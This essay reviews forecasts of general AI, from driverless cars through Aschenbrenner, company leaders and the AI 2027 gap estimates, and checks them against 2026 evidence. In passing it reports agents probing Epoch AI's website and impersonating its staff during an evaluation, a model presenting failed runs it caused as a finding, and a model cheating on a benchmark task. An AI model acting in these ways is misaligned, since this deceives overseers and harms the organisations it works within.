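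Urmson seems to have understood the difference well by March 2016. People had read that driverless cars were three years away, or thirty, and he told an audience in Austin that the answer was "a bit of both". The cars would come first to places with good weather and easy roads, he said. The Phoenix area has both, and Waymo's public service arrived there four years later, which gives a delay ratio of 1.3 for the three-year estimate, while the thirty-year estimate runs until 2046.

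## Language models: scale plus a few additions

Engineers improved driverless cars by finding one rare problem after another, and nobody could tell how many were left. Language models seemed different, because developers could estimate before training a larger model how much better it would predict text. Some researchers concluded that the main method for reaching general intelligence already existed, and that the remaining work was to build bigger models and fix a short list of weaknesses.

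### Why the remaining work looked like engineering

A language model is a neural network that learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) over trillions of tokens of text. Scaling means training a larger network on more text with more computation.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a model's average prediction error, or loss, falls smoothly as computation grows, provided that the network and the supply of text grow too:

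loss ∝ computation^(−0.05)

Every tenfold increase in computation cuts the loss by about 11%, a pattern that held over more than a millionfold range. These modest reductions came with large changes in what the models could do. In 2019, GPT-2 could barely stay on topic for a couple of paragraphs. Four years later, GPT-4 beat most high-school students on college entrance exams.

But the formula predicts only loss, not how low the loss must fall before a model can plan a project or notice its own mistakes. So anyone who expected scaling to produce AGI also had to assume that the missing abilities would emerge along the way or be easy to add.

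### "The game is over"

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, May 2022) described Gato, a DeepMind network that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. Gato turned words, images, button presses and joint positions into one long sequence of tokens, then predicted what came next, much as a language model does. It reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of 604 control tasks. O'Reilly's *Scaling False Peaks* points out that the achievement was that one model did all of this, and that learning Space Invaders did not damage its ability to hold a conversation. Gato had only 1.2 billion adjustable values, compared with 175 billion in GPT-3, so it could be made much bigger.

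The journalist Tristan Greene argued in an opinion piece that Gato was not a step towards AGI. Nando de Freitas, one of Gato's senior developers, replied on Twitter: "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" The Next Web's *DeepMind researcher claims new Gato AI could lead to AGI* reprints his thread, which listed the work still to do. Models had to become bigger, safer, more efficient with computation and faster at producing output. They also needed smarter memory, more modalities (kinds of input and output, such as images and sound), "innovative data" and "on/offline", presumably short for learning both from live experience and from recordings. He wrote that solving these "scaling challenges" would deliver AGI, and that research on them was needed but philosophy about symbols was not.

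De Freitas gave no date, so his claim has no delay ratio. The press overstated it. The Independent's *‘The Game is Over’* reported that DeepMind believed it was on the verge of human-level AI and that Gato only needed scaling up. But de Freitas had labelled the statement as his own opinion, and most of his list was not about size. He claimed that every remaining problem was of a kind researchers already knew how to work on. That was still bold, though some of his items, such as "smarter memory", were too broad to earn him much credit for foresight.

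Greene replied that Gato was like a games console that stores 600 games, whereas a general intelligence could learn new things without prior training. He feared that AGI was decades or even centuries away. Gary Marcus granted that de Freitas wanted more than a larger model, but objected that Gato was as unreliable as its predecessors. The Decoder's *Is Gato a precursor for general artificial intelligence?* reports that he considered it hubris to expect AGI from scaling alone. Greene's comparison slightly understated Gato's abilities, because Reed and colleagues had some success teaching it new tasks with a small amount of extra data. But it still needed that extra training, and none of its results showed that a larger version would not.

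### Aschenbrenner's three trends

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a much more specific case in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays he published in June 2024. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and expected it to look like a "drop-in remote worker". A company would onboard this agent like a new employee. It would message colleagues, use the same software, and work alone for weeks to finish a large project.

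| Source of progress | Rate he assumed | Expected gain from GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| More computation for training | About 3-fold a year | 100- to 1,000-fold |
| Better algorithms | About 3-fold a year | 10- to 1,000-fold |
| Unhobbling | No single rate | A chatbot becomes an agent |

The first two gains multiply, because a better algorithm gets more out of each unit of computation. Aschenbrenner put each at half an order of magnitude a year, so together they give a tenfold gain every year. His best guess for the whole period was a gain of about 100,000-fold, roughly equal to the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and expected a second jump of that size to take models to the level of experts.

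"Unhobbling" was his word for removing limits on what a trained model can do. A person would do badly on a hard maths problem if they had to give the first answer that came to mind, and early chatbots worked under much the same restriction. GPT-4 alone solved about 2% of one set of real software problems, while agent software that let a model plan and test its work raised the figure to between 14% and 23%.

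Aschenbrenner named three remaining limits of language models. They lacked the background knowledge that a new employee picks up about a company, they could not think about a problem for long, and they could not use a computer as people do. On the second limit, he assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, or 240,000 tokens in a 40-hour week. A chatbot of 2024 could use only a few hundred coherently. He suspected that a small amount of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for success, might be enough to fix this.

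His first two trends have held up well. Effective computing power has grown slightly faster than his figure of tenfold a year, according to the numbers in Astral Codex Ten's review of Cotra's forecast. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that spending on computation is growing 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI. Both sets of figures include computers that serve customers, so they do not measure the largest training runs directly. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* finds that growth could continue to the end of the decade, when the largest models would use 1,000 times as much computation as those of 2025 and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

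The comparison with schoolchildren is the weaker part of the argument because it ranks models by their test results. GPT-4 could pass exams that most teenagers would fail, but it could not do a summer job that most of them could manage. Another jump of the same size would mainly predict better exam results. Whether AI can do a remote worker's job depends much more on unhobbling, which has no unit of measurement and no trend line.

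### Both lists in December 2026

| Item | Who named it | State | What produced the progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, cheaper and faster models | Both | Continuing | Scaling and steady engineering |
| More modalities | De Freitas | Largely closed for images, less so for robots | Scaling with new kinds of data |
| Reasoning | Aschenbrenner; de Freitas only loosely | Largely closed where answers can be checked | A new training method applied to scaled models |
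| Tool and computer use | Aschenbrenner | Closing quickly | Training on such tasks, and better software around the model |
| Long tasks | Aschenbrenner | About a day in software, not yet weeks | Scaling, reasoning and agent software |
| Memory | Both | Partly closed | Longer inputs and saved notes |
| Learning on the job | Both, loosely | First clear gains | Too early to say |
| Safety | De Freitas | Open | Neither scaling nor any method has been enough |

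Reasoning improved first. In September 2024, three months after Aschenbrenner's essays, OpenAI released o1, a model that it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. The basic procedure is simple:

1. Give the model a problem whose answer a computer can check.
2. Let it write out a long chain of reasoning.
3. If the final answer is right, adjust the model to make that sort of reasoning more likely.
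4. Repeat with many other problems.

GPT-4 had done only slightly better than guessing on a test of science questions written for people with doctorates. The new model scored 70%, about as well as the specialists. In December 2024 its successor, o3, solved 25% of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems of which earlier models could solve almost none. In 2026 GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% on the hardest versions, according to the newsletter Latent Space.

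Neither scale nor a new method alone easily explains this advance. Reinforcement learning is decades old, but it had not worked well for long reasoning in earlier language models because they rarely reached a correct answer that could be rewarded. Scaling produced models that succeeded often enough to learn from their own attempts, and developers could also use the correct solutions to train the next model. Aschenbrenner's guess about reinforcement learning was therefore good, though companies went on to use far more than a small amount of it. The method has worked best in mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked much faster than in fields such as business strategy.

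Computer use took longer. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports that in February the researcher Anson Ho asked two agents to move a finished article from Google Docs to a publishing site. Anthropic's Claude struggled to copy and paste, so it scrolled down the page and read it one screenshot at a time. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text but invented the footnotes. Ho also cited measurements by METR, which estimates models' time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's headline figures. Both were doubling about twice a year, so computer use was roughly three years behind.

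Progress since then has been fast. In September OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that its new model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took about 40 minutes per task. The company's previous model had scored 65.7% and taken about 75 minutes. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which models play the strategy game Slay the Spire by clicking on the screen. In six months the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty. At the hardest setting the best model won 20%, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players.

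METR found that the length of software tasks AI models could complete rose from a few seconds in 2020 to almost an hour in 2024. In February 2026 Epoch AI expected models to complete tasks about a day long half the time by December. The AI worker Aschenbrenner predicted would have to complete projects that take weeks, which is much harder. If the risk of an unrecoverable mistake stays the same each day, a model that finishes half of its one-day tasks will finish only about one in a thousand of its ten-day projects (0.5^10).

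Memory has improved through engineering more than through any single discovery. GPT-3 could take in about 2,000 tokens at once, and several later models can take in a million. Most developers achieved this by extending the transformer rather than switching to S4, the network design de Freitas had offered as an example. Saved notes also help. GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 when software preserved its reasoning, a very clear case of unhobbling because the model itself did not change.

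A model with a large memory does not necessarily get better at a job with practice. Ou, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, found that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game. This is real progress on something both men had asked for, but ten games is not much practice, and researchers still listed continual learning among the missing abilities in 2025.

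Safety, second on de Freitas's list of improvements, has progressed least. According to Epoch AI, AI agents probed its website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff in October 2026, during another organisation's alignment evaluation. They reached no private data, but an employer would hesitate to give such an agent the passwords that a remote worker needs.

### The remote worker at Epoch AI

Epoch has tested a claim very close to Aschenbrenner's by giving models its own employees' work. In the October 2026 round, which Mantell and Stewart describe, six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got its own workspace and Google account and about as much background as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

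Epoch's staff graded the results by the standards they would apply to a colleague's work. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Epoch would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it.

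Newer models took the test in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did reach contractor level at analysing a data centre.

The failures were mostly errors of judgement. On research tasks, according to Hong, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models. Fable 5.1 produced a chart too cluttered to read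 easily, even though it had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style to follow.

These look like gaps that Aschenbrenner didn't list. He thought a model needed background knowledge, time to think and a computer, and Epoch supplied at least some of all three. He mentioned error correction as part of longer thinking, but a model can't correct an error it mistakes for a discovery. Ho had warned in February that removing one obstacle to automating a job tends to reveal another. For example, if a model could write better questions for Epoch's podcast than the staff do, the hard part would become asking good follow-up questions during the recording. Ho thought people who equate a job with a few known tasks will predict its automation too early.

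Epoch's standard is demanding, and research probably calls for more judgement than most remote work. A new employee would also get comments on a first draft, but comments may not help a model much, since in February Ho gave Claude about forty over two rounds on an article and still would rather have rewritten it from scratch. Models also fall well short on tests of other kinds of work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an agent completes a real freelance project, such as an architectural drawing or a video, at least as well as the professional who was paid for it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a score of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index appeared. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the best model succeeded 51% of the time on a July test of multi-step office work across personnel, IT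 and customer-service systems.

Some heavy users are more impressed. Latent Space called GPT-6 Astra a fully capable AI engineer after its writers tried the model on every practical task they could think of. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the business professor Ethan Mollick calling Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", a fair name for something that excels at some tasks and fails at neighbouring ones. Aschenbrenner also expected models to do the job of an AI researcher by 2027, but the evidence for that is weaker. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. The better model achieved 15% of the human method's improvement.

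Aschenbrenner's deadline is the end of 2027, and 30 of the 42 months he allowed have passed, so the delay ratio is at least 0.7 and could still end up at 1. All three limits he named have loosened, so he was right about the direction. Progress at Epoch is also quick. If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose by 17 points in about a month, and Epoch has already partly automated one simple charting task. But the last points will probably be the hardest to gain, as they were for driverless cars. In February Ho gave AI even odds of managing his three test tasks by dates ranging from late 2027 to early 2029, and he expected to still have his job after that.

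The time horizon gives another rough check. Going from one-day tasks to ten-day projects takes 3.3 doublings, or about 20 months at two doublings a year. Starting from December 2026, models would reach ten-day projects in August 2028, eight months after the deadline, for a delay ratio of 1.2. They would still fail half of these projects, a rate no employer would accept from staff. But Bogaart and colleagues report that Fable 5.2 scored above the earlier trend on Epoch's index, so the time horizon may now be doubling more than twice a year.

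## Company leaders' dates for general intelligence

Aschenbrenner had left OpenAI when he published his forecast, but current leaders of AI companies also give dates for general intelligence. Their forecasts are unusually well informed because they see new models months before the public does. They also need investors to pay for the next models, which makes their forecasts unusually hard to trust.

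The table covers Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk, who founded xAI.

| Speaker and occasion | What would count | Obstacles named | Date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, interview on X, April 2024 | AI smarter than any single human | Supply of chips, then of electricity | Around the end of 2025 | Missed; delay ratio at least 1.6 |
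| Amodei, podcast interview, November 2024 | "Powerful AI", better than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields | Running out of data; limits on computing clusters; loss of chip supply | 2026 or 2027 | Partly met, partly open |
| Altman, blog post, January 2025 | Agents that "join the workforce" and change what companies produce | None | 2025 | Roughly half a year late |
| Musk, Davos, January 2026 | AI smarter than any single human | Electricity | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | Open |
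| Altman, August 2026 | An internal system that he would call AGI | None | End of 2026 | Open for a few more weeks |
| Brockman, press briefing, September 2026 | Systems "generally smarter than humans" | None | Already here | Disputed |
| Hassabis, newspaper interview, October 2026 | Every cognitive ability people have | Scientific creativity, judging by the test he proposes | Late 2028 to late 2029 | Open |

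### Dates that have passed

Like Moravec, Musk named resources as the obstacles, and companies went on to obtain them. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained the model on more than 100,000 graphics processors. The capability did not arrive by Musk's deadline. In October 2025, GPT-5 scored 57% on a definition of AGI based on a well-educated adult, a much lower standard than the smartest person alive. Three weeks after the deadline, Musk set a new date for the same milestone. He had also told the *New York Times* in 2020 that AI would be vastly smarter than people in less than five years. The delay ratio for that forecast is now at least 1.3.

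Altman's 2025 prediction was more modest, and he hedged it with "may". Agents did go on sale that year. But even at OpenAI, the median researcher was using coding agents "only in modest amounts" at the start of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026). By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day.

Amodei predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That October he said this was true at Anthropic and some of the companies it works with. It was far from true of programmers in general, and he had not said whether his prediction was about them or only about those companies.

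### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI met one of its dates. In October 2025 Altman announced two goals, an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, and warned that the company might totally fail. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI declared that it had reached the first goal, which gives a delay ratio of 1. It defined the intern as a system that can do clearly specified research work under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days.

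This definition doesn't say how often the system has to succeed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimated how often agents finish the tasks that researchers give them without any human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
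| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If agents had a constant risk of failure per hour of work, doubling a task's length would square the success rate, reducing it from 46% to 21%. The actual rate for the longer tasks is 35%, so length is only part of the difficulty. Success also depends heavily on the kind of task. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

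In these figures, the success rate falls by about a quarter when task length doubles. If that pattern continued, agents would complete about 20% of three-day tasks unaided. OpenAI's definition allows for human direction, and in the six months before the September announcement, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. The claim to have built an intern is therefore fair, as long as it doesn't imply that the agents can be left to work alone for three days.

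The rise since March is harder to interpret. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate. People who learn which tasks suit an agent will see it succeed more often even if it hasn't improved. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded.

These results are much weaker than benchmarks would suggest. Extrapolating from benchmark scores gives an estimate that the best models could complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares this estimate with OpenAI's data and finds that it is 133 times as long as the equivalent figure inside OpenAI, which would be about 12 minutes. The comparison probably understates the agents' ability somewhat, because every benchmark task has a solution and some of the researchers' requests may be impossible. But only a very large number of impossible requests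 could explain a gap of that size.

OpenAI's staff find the agents useful. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the median respondent in a survey of 101 people would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to them. Each researcher's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day. But eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, discussing an earlier, lower figure, noted that OpenAI had not shown that more running time produces proportionally more science.

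The second goal depends on abilities that the intern mostly lacks. In September people still set OpenAI's research priorities and judged which ideas to pursue, and little of what agents wrote was high-level planning. Researchers interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' judgement and complained of "AI slop". They said that the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra's development had come from people, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped to produce key insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI gave itself 29 months to develop the automated researcher, and 14 have passed.

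### Amodei's forecast, part by part

Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI" to AGI. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* defines it by a list of properties, which makes his forecast easier to check than most. He wrote that it could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In an interview a month later, he extrapolated from recent progress to 2026 or 2027. He also said that convincing reasons to expect a longer wait were rapidly running out, which is closer than most leaders have come to saying that hardly any obstacles remain.

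| Property | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics and writing | Met in mathematics, not yet shown across most fields |
| Can use everything a remote worker uses, including a mouse and keyboard | Largely met |
| Completes tasks of hours, days or weeks alone, asking questions when necessary | Hours about half the time or less; weeks not yet |
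| Runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person | Copies very likely; speed depends on the task |

The forecast looks best in mathematics. In October OpenAI published a large set of results from an internal model, many with formalized proofs. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, but the rest of the collection goes well beyond what any one mathematician produces. Computer use has also improved, and Brockman says in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that it has "crossed the threshold" for him.

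Working alone for weeks is the property furthest from being met, and the others are much less useful without it. A million copies of a brilliant system that needed help every day would require a huge number of supervisors. Amodei's forecast also requires one system to have all of these properties, so successes by different models in different fields don't fulfill it.

His forecast cannot be judged wrong at the end of 2026, because he gave 2026 as an early possibility and a third of the time to the end of 2027 remains. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, cites a looser forecast with a slightly later deadline. At Davos in January 2025, he said AI would be "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years, which means by January 2028 at the latest.

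### How Hassabis's estimate shortened

Hassabis used to be the most cautious of the five. His definition of general intelligence has stayed much the same, while his dates have moved closer. The 2026 figures below come from *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (The Paper).

| When he spoke | Forecast | Implied arrival |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 |
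| April 2026 | Very likely within five years | By spring 2031 |
| June 2026 | Three to five years, give or take a year | Mid-2029 to mid-2031 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

The later end of his range came about twenty months closer in the four months between June and October, more than the passage of time explains, so he had changed his mind. His estimates shifted less smoothly than they appear to in the table. In January 2026 he gave only even odds of AGI by the end of the decade, and Kanchwala notes that news outlets disagree about his earlier figures. I. J. Good's expected wait grew instead, from 16 years to 24.

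Hassabis's expected wait for general intelligence shrank much more than his list of missing abilities. At Davos in January 2026, he said models could not yet come up with the right scientific question. At a summit in India a month later, he said they also lacked continual learning, planning over long periods, and consistency, meaning that systems brilliant at some problems still fail at easy ones. In April he called computing power the biggest bottleneck. Models had not clearly gained any of the four abilities by October. OpenAI's success rates of 79% and 25% on different research tasks illustrate the inconsistency he described. He seems to expect these gaps to close faster than he once did, but that forecast about the speed of research is harder to check than a claim that they have closed.

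The Paper attributes Demis Hassabis's confidence partly to Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he also runs. Isomorphic plans to apply for its first human trial by the end of 2026. That would be an achievement, but a specialised system for designing drugs is weak evidence about general intelligence.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

At the end of a press briefing on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's Greg Brockman said he personally thought the company had reached AGI. He said people might look back on this model as the one that did it, but left people to decide for themselves. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras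 Tour*).

Such a statement would once have had serious financial consequences, because under OpenAI's original agreement with Microsoft, Microsoft's exclusive rights to the technology would have ended once AGI arrived. According to *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体 (TMTPost), the two companies weakened the link between AGI and their contract terms in 2025 and again in April 2026, so that OpenAI's payments no longer depend on its technical progress. By September, OpenAI could announce AGI without having to prove it to Microsoft, which had billions of dollars at stake.

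Most of the experts who responded were unconvinced. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told the Australian magazine Information Age he was confident that there were trivial things an eight-year-old can do that Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected that "generally smarter than humans" doesn't specify which humans, at what, or with which tools. The foundation behind ARC-AGI-3, the puzzle benchmark that Brockman had celebrated, called Astra meaningful progress but said it was not claiming the model was AGI. Altman had recently dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term", though he also said it was "sort of" here.

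When Jensen Huang of Nvidia agreed with Brockman, Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* accepts that Huang's statement sounded like marketing but makes a similar complaint about Marcus, who helped write a definition of AGI and then shifted the debate to ten harder requirements, some of them closer to superintelligence. Both criticisms seem right, since no evidence could disprove a claim that has no test or a critic who keeps raising the standard.

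Brockman and Hassabis disagree mainly about how to treat the weaknesses that remain. Hassabis's AGI has "all the cognitive capabilities the brain has", according to a July essay of his quoted in TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'*, so a single missing ability rules a system out. Brockman asks whether the whole system behaves as people would expect of a real AI, so he accepts a good workaround for a missing ability. In the Stratechery interview, he treated whether a model must store new memories in its own network as a detail, because agents that write notes to themselves have got much further than anyone expected. He had earlier said that OpenAI was 80% of the way to AGI and that models still fell short because they were "not fully connected to the world", according to *Brockman says we are 80 percent of the way to AGI*. That problem has more to do with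 installation than intelligence, and Astra's ability to operate ordinary software partly solves it.

Hassabis has also proposed training a system only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it works out general relativity, as Einstein had by 1915. He calls this the Einstein Test. It is a good test of originality, because the system could not have read the answer, but it is much stricter than his own definition, since almost every human who has ever lived would fail it. A failure would also be hard to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models learn from, so a system might fail from lack of data rather than lack of imagination. The Einstein Test isn't needed to show that Astra falls short of Hassabis's definition, because its weaknesses in continual learning and consistency already show this.

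### What leaders know and what they gain

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 around August 2022 and released it the following March, so its staff had the model about seven months before the public did. Such early access should help leaders predict the next year, but it helps much less with 2029, because nobody has seen the models of 2029 yet. Leaders with early access can still misjudge the near future. Brockman told Stratechery that he had not expected people to love the first version of ChatGPT, partly because his colleagues were used to GPT-4 and saw only flaws in the older model behind it.

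Company leaders have a clear commercial interest in predicting that AGI will arrive soon. OpenAI, last valued at more than $852 billion, is preparing to sell shares to the public, and Walsh remarked that it needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. TMTPost reports that the company expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. Huang's company, Nvidia, sells chips used for AI computing.

Self-interest does not explain everything these leaders say. Hassabis had much the same reasons as Altman to promise AGI soon, yet for years he gave later dates. Altman has also played down AGI's importance. The journalist Alex Heath quotes him saying in 2024 that it would come sooner than most people think and "matter much less". *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety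 rules on the same weekend that the company announced its research intern. Amodei has proposed slowing development too. Warning that a product is dangerously powerful can help advertise it, but binding rules would also restrict the company that asks for them.

In the documents for its share sale, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Meeting it requires progress at twice the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. The statement deserves more trust because misleading investors in such a document is illegal, though companies also have a legal motive to list every conceivable risk. METR, which had access to internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and thought AI assistance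 probably explained most of the increase. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes that Anthropic has probably crossed the threshold already. But METR did not run a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Altman's forecast for the end of 2026 will be even harder to check, because he promised only an internal system that he himself would call AGI. OpenAI could announce that it has one without letting anyone else examine it. TMTPost suggests the fairer standard of clearly outperforming people on a broad set of economically valuable tasks chosen by someone outside the company.

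## Two itemised lists of remaining gaps from 2025

Company leaders usually give a date but say little about what has to happen first. In two works from 2025, forecasters who don't sell AI models listed the remaining gaps and judged how hard each would be to close. The first list covers the gaps to an AI that could take over the coding at an AI company, and the second covers the gaps to AGI.

### From a benchmark to a superhuman coder

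In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and soon far surpass people. The first big step is a superhuman coder. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) define this as an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, 30 times as fast, and cheaply enough that the company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers. Under this definition, people can still decide what to research.

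Lifland and Jurkovic built two models to predict when this would happen. One simply extended the trend in time horizons. Lifland put more weight on the other, "benchmarks and gaps", which has five steps:

1. Forecast when AI will saturate RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks such as making a piece of code run faster.
2. List the gaps between an AI that can do this and a superhuman coder.
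3. Estimate how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 rate of progress.
4. Add up the months.
5. Shorten the total, because AI will speed up the research.

They set saturation at a score of 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human could average with eight hours for each task. The best model at the time scored about 0.6, slightly below the human median of 0.66. They left out two of the benchmark's seven tasks, one of them because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated at it.

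FutureSearch, a forecasting company, made its own estimates with the same method. The table gives each forecaster's median in months of progress at the 2024 rate.

| Gap | What the AI must be able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Coding projects of about a month, with clear instructions, at 80% success | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Work in codebases of over 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
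| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description, without ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Handle several codebases that depend on each other | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialisation | Work on the actual projects of a leading AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Run 30 times as many agents as engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other gaps | Whatever the list has missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
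| Sum of medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

Unlike Simon, Lenat and Musk, these forecasters explicitly allowed for obstacles they had not thought of, assigning between 9% and 20% of the total to the row for other gaps.

The sums of medians in the last row are lower than the medians of the total time, because long overruns add more to the total than quick successes subtract. Each estimate is skewed, since a gap can take years longer than expected but can't take less than zero time. For example, Lifland's median for feedback loops is six months, but he gave it a 10% chance of taking more than 45 months, and the mean of his distribution is about 21 months. The difference would disappear only if the gaps were perfectly correlated, and the model used a correlation of 0.7.

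The fifth step cuts Lifland's 42.5 months to about 22, by a rough calculation from his estimates and the model's assumptions. His median estimate was that a superhuman coder would make algorithms improve 8.5 times as fast as they otherwise would. The model attributes half of AI progress in 2024 to better algorithms and half to more computing power, which AI would not speed up. On these figures, overall progress is about twice as fast as in 2024 by the middle of the list. If AI saturated RE-Bench around the end of 2026, a superhuman coder would follow in late 2028, which is consistent with the model's published median for Lifland of December 2028.

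| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median from benchmarks and gaps | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Median after considering other factors | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

All but one of these medians are later than 2027. The scenario used 2027 because it was among the most likely single years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing, and that changing the story would have been annoying. It suggests reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed. If no superhuman coder exists at the end of 2027, the story will have been wrong, but most of the median dates behind it will not yet have passed.

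### Disputes about the size of the gaps

FutureSearch accepted the method but disagreed about the numbers. Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch explained that its biggest disagreement was about feedback. Developers can train a coding model on problems with automatic tests, but much real work has none. If a task takes a person six months, collecting good examples or checking the AI's attempts could take about as long. FutureSearch also doubted that success with small changes is much evidence of success with changes to enormous codebases. It expected the cost of using AI to fall about tenfold a year, while Lifland and Jurkovic relied on an estimate of fiftyfold. Its best guess at an unforeseen difficulty was teamwork, since agents sharing a project have to divide it up, agree on an approach and combine the results.

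Lifland partly agreed about feedback, writing that progress on easily graded tasks had repeatedly surprised him but had affected real work less than he expected. Evidence from 2026 suggests that FutureSearch was right to worry about this gap. Hong reported that no model met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees. The failures were mostly errors of judgement, which are hard to catch with an automatic test.

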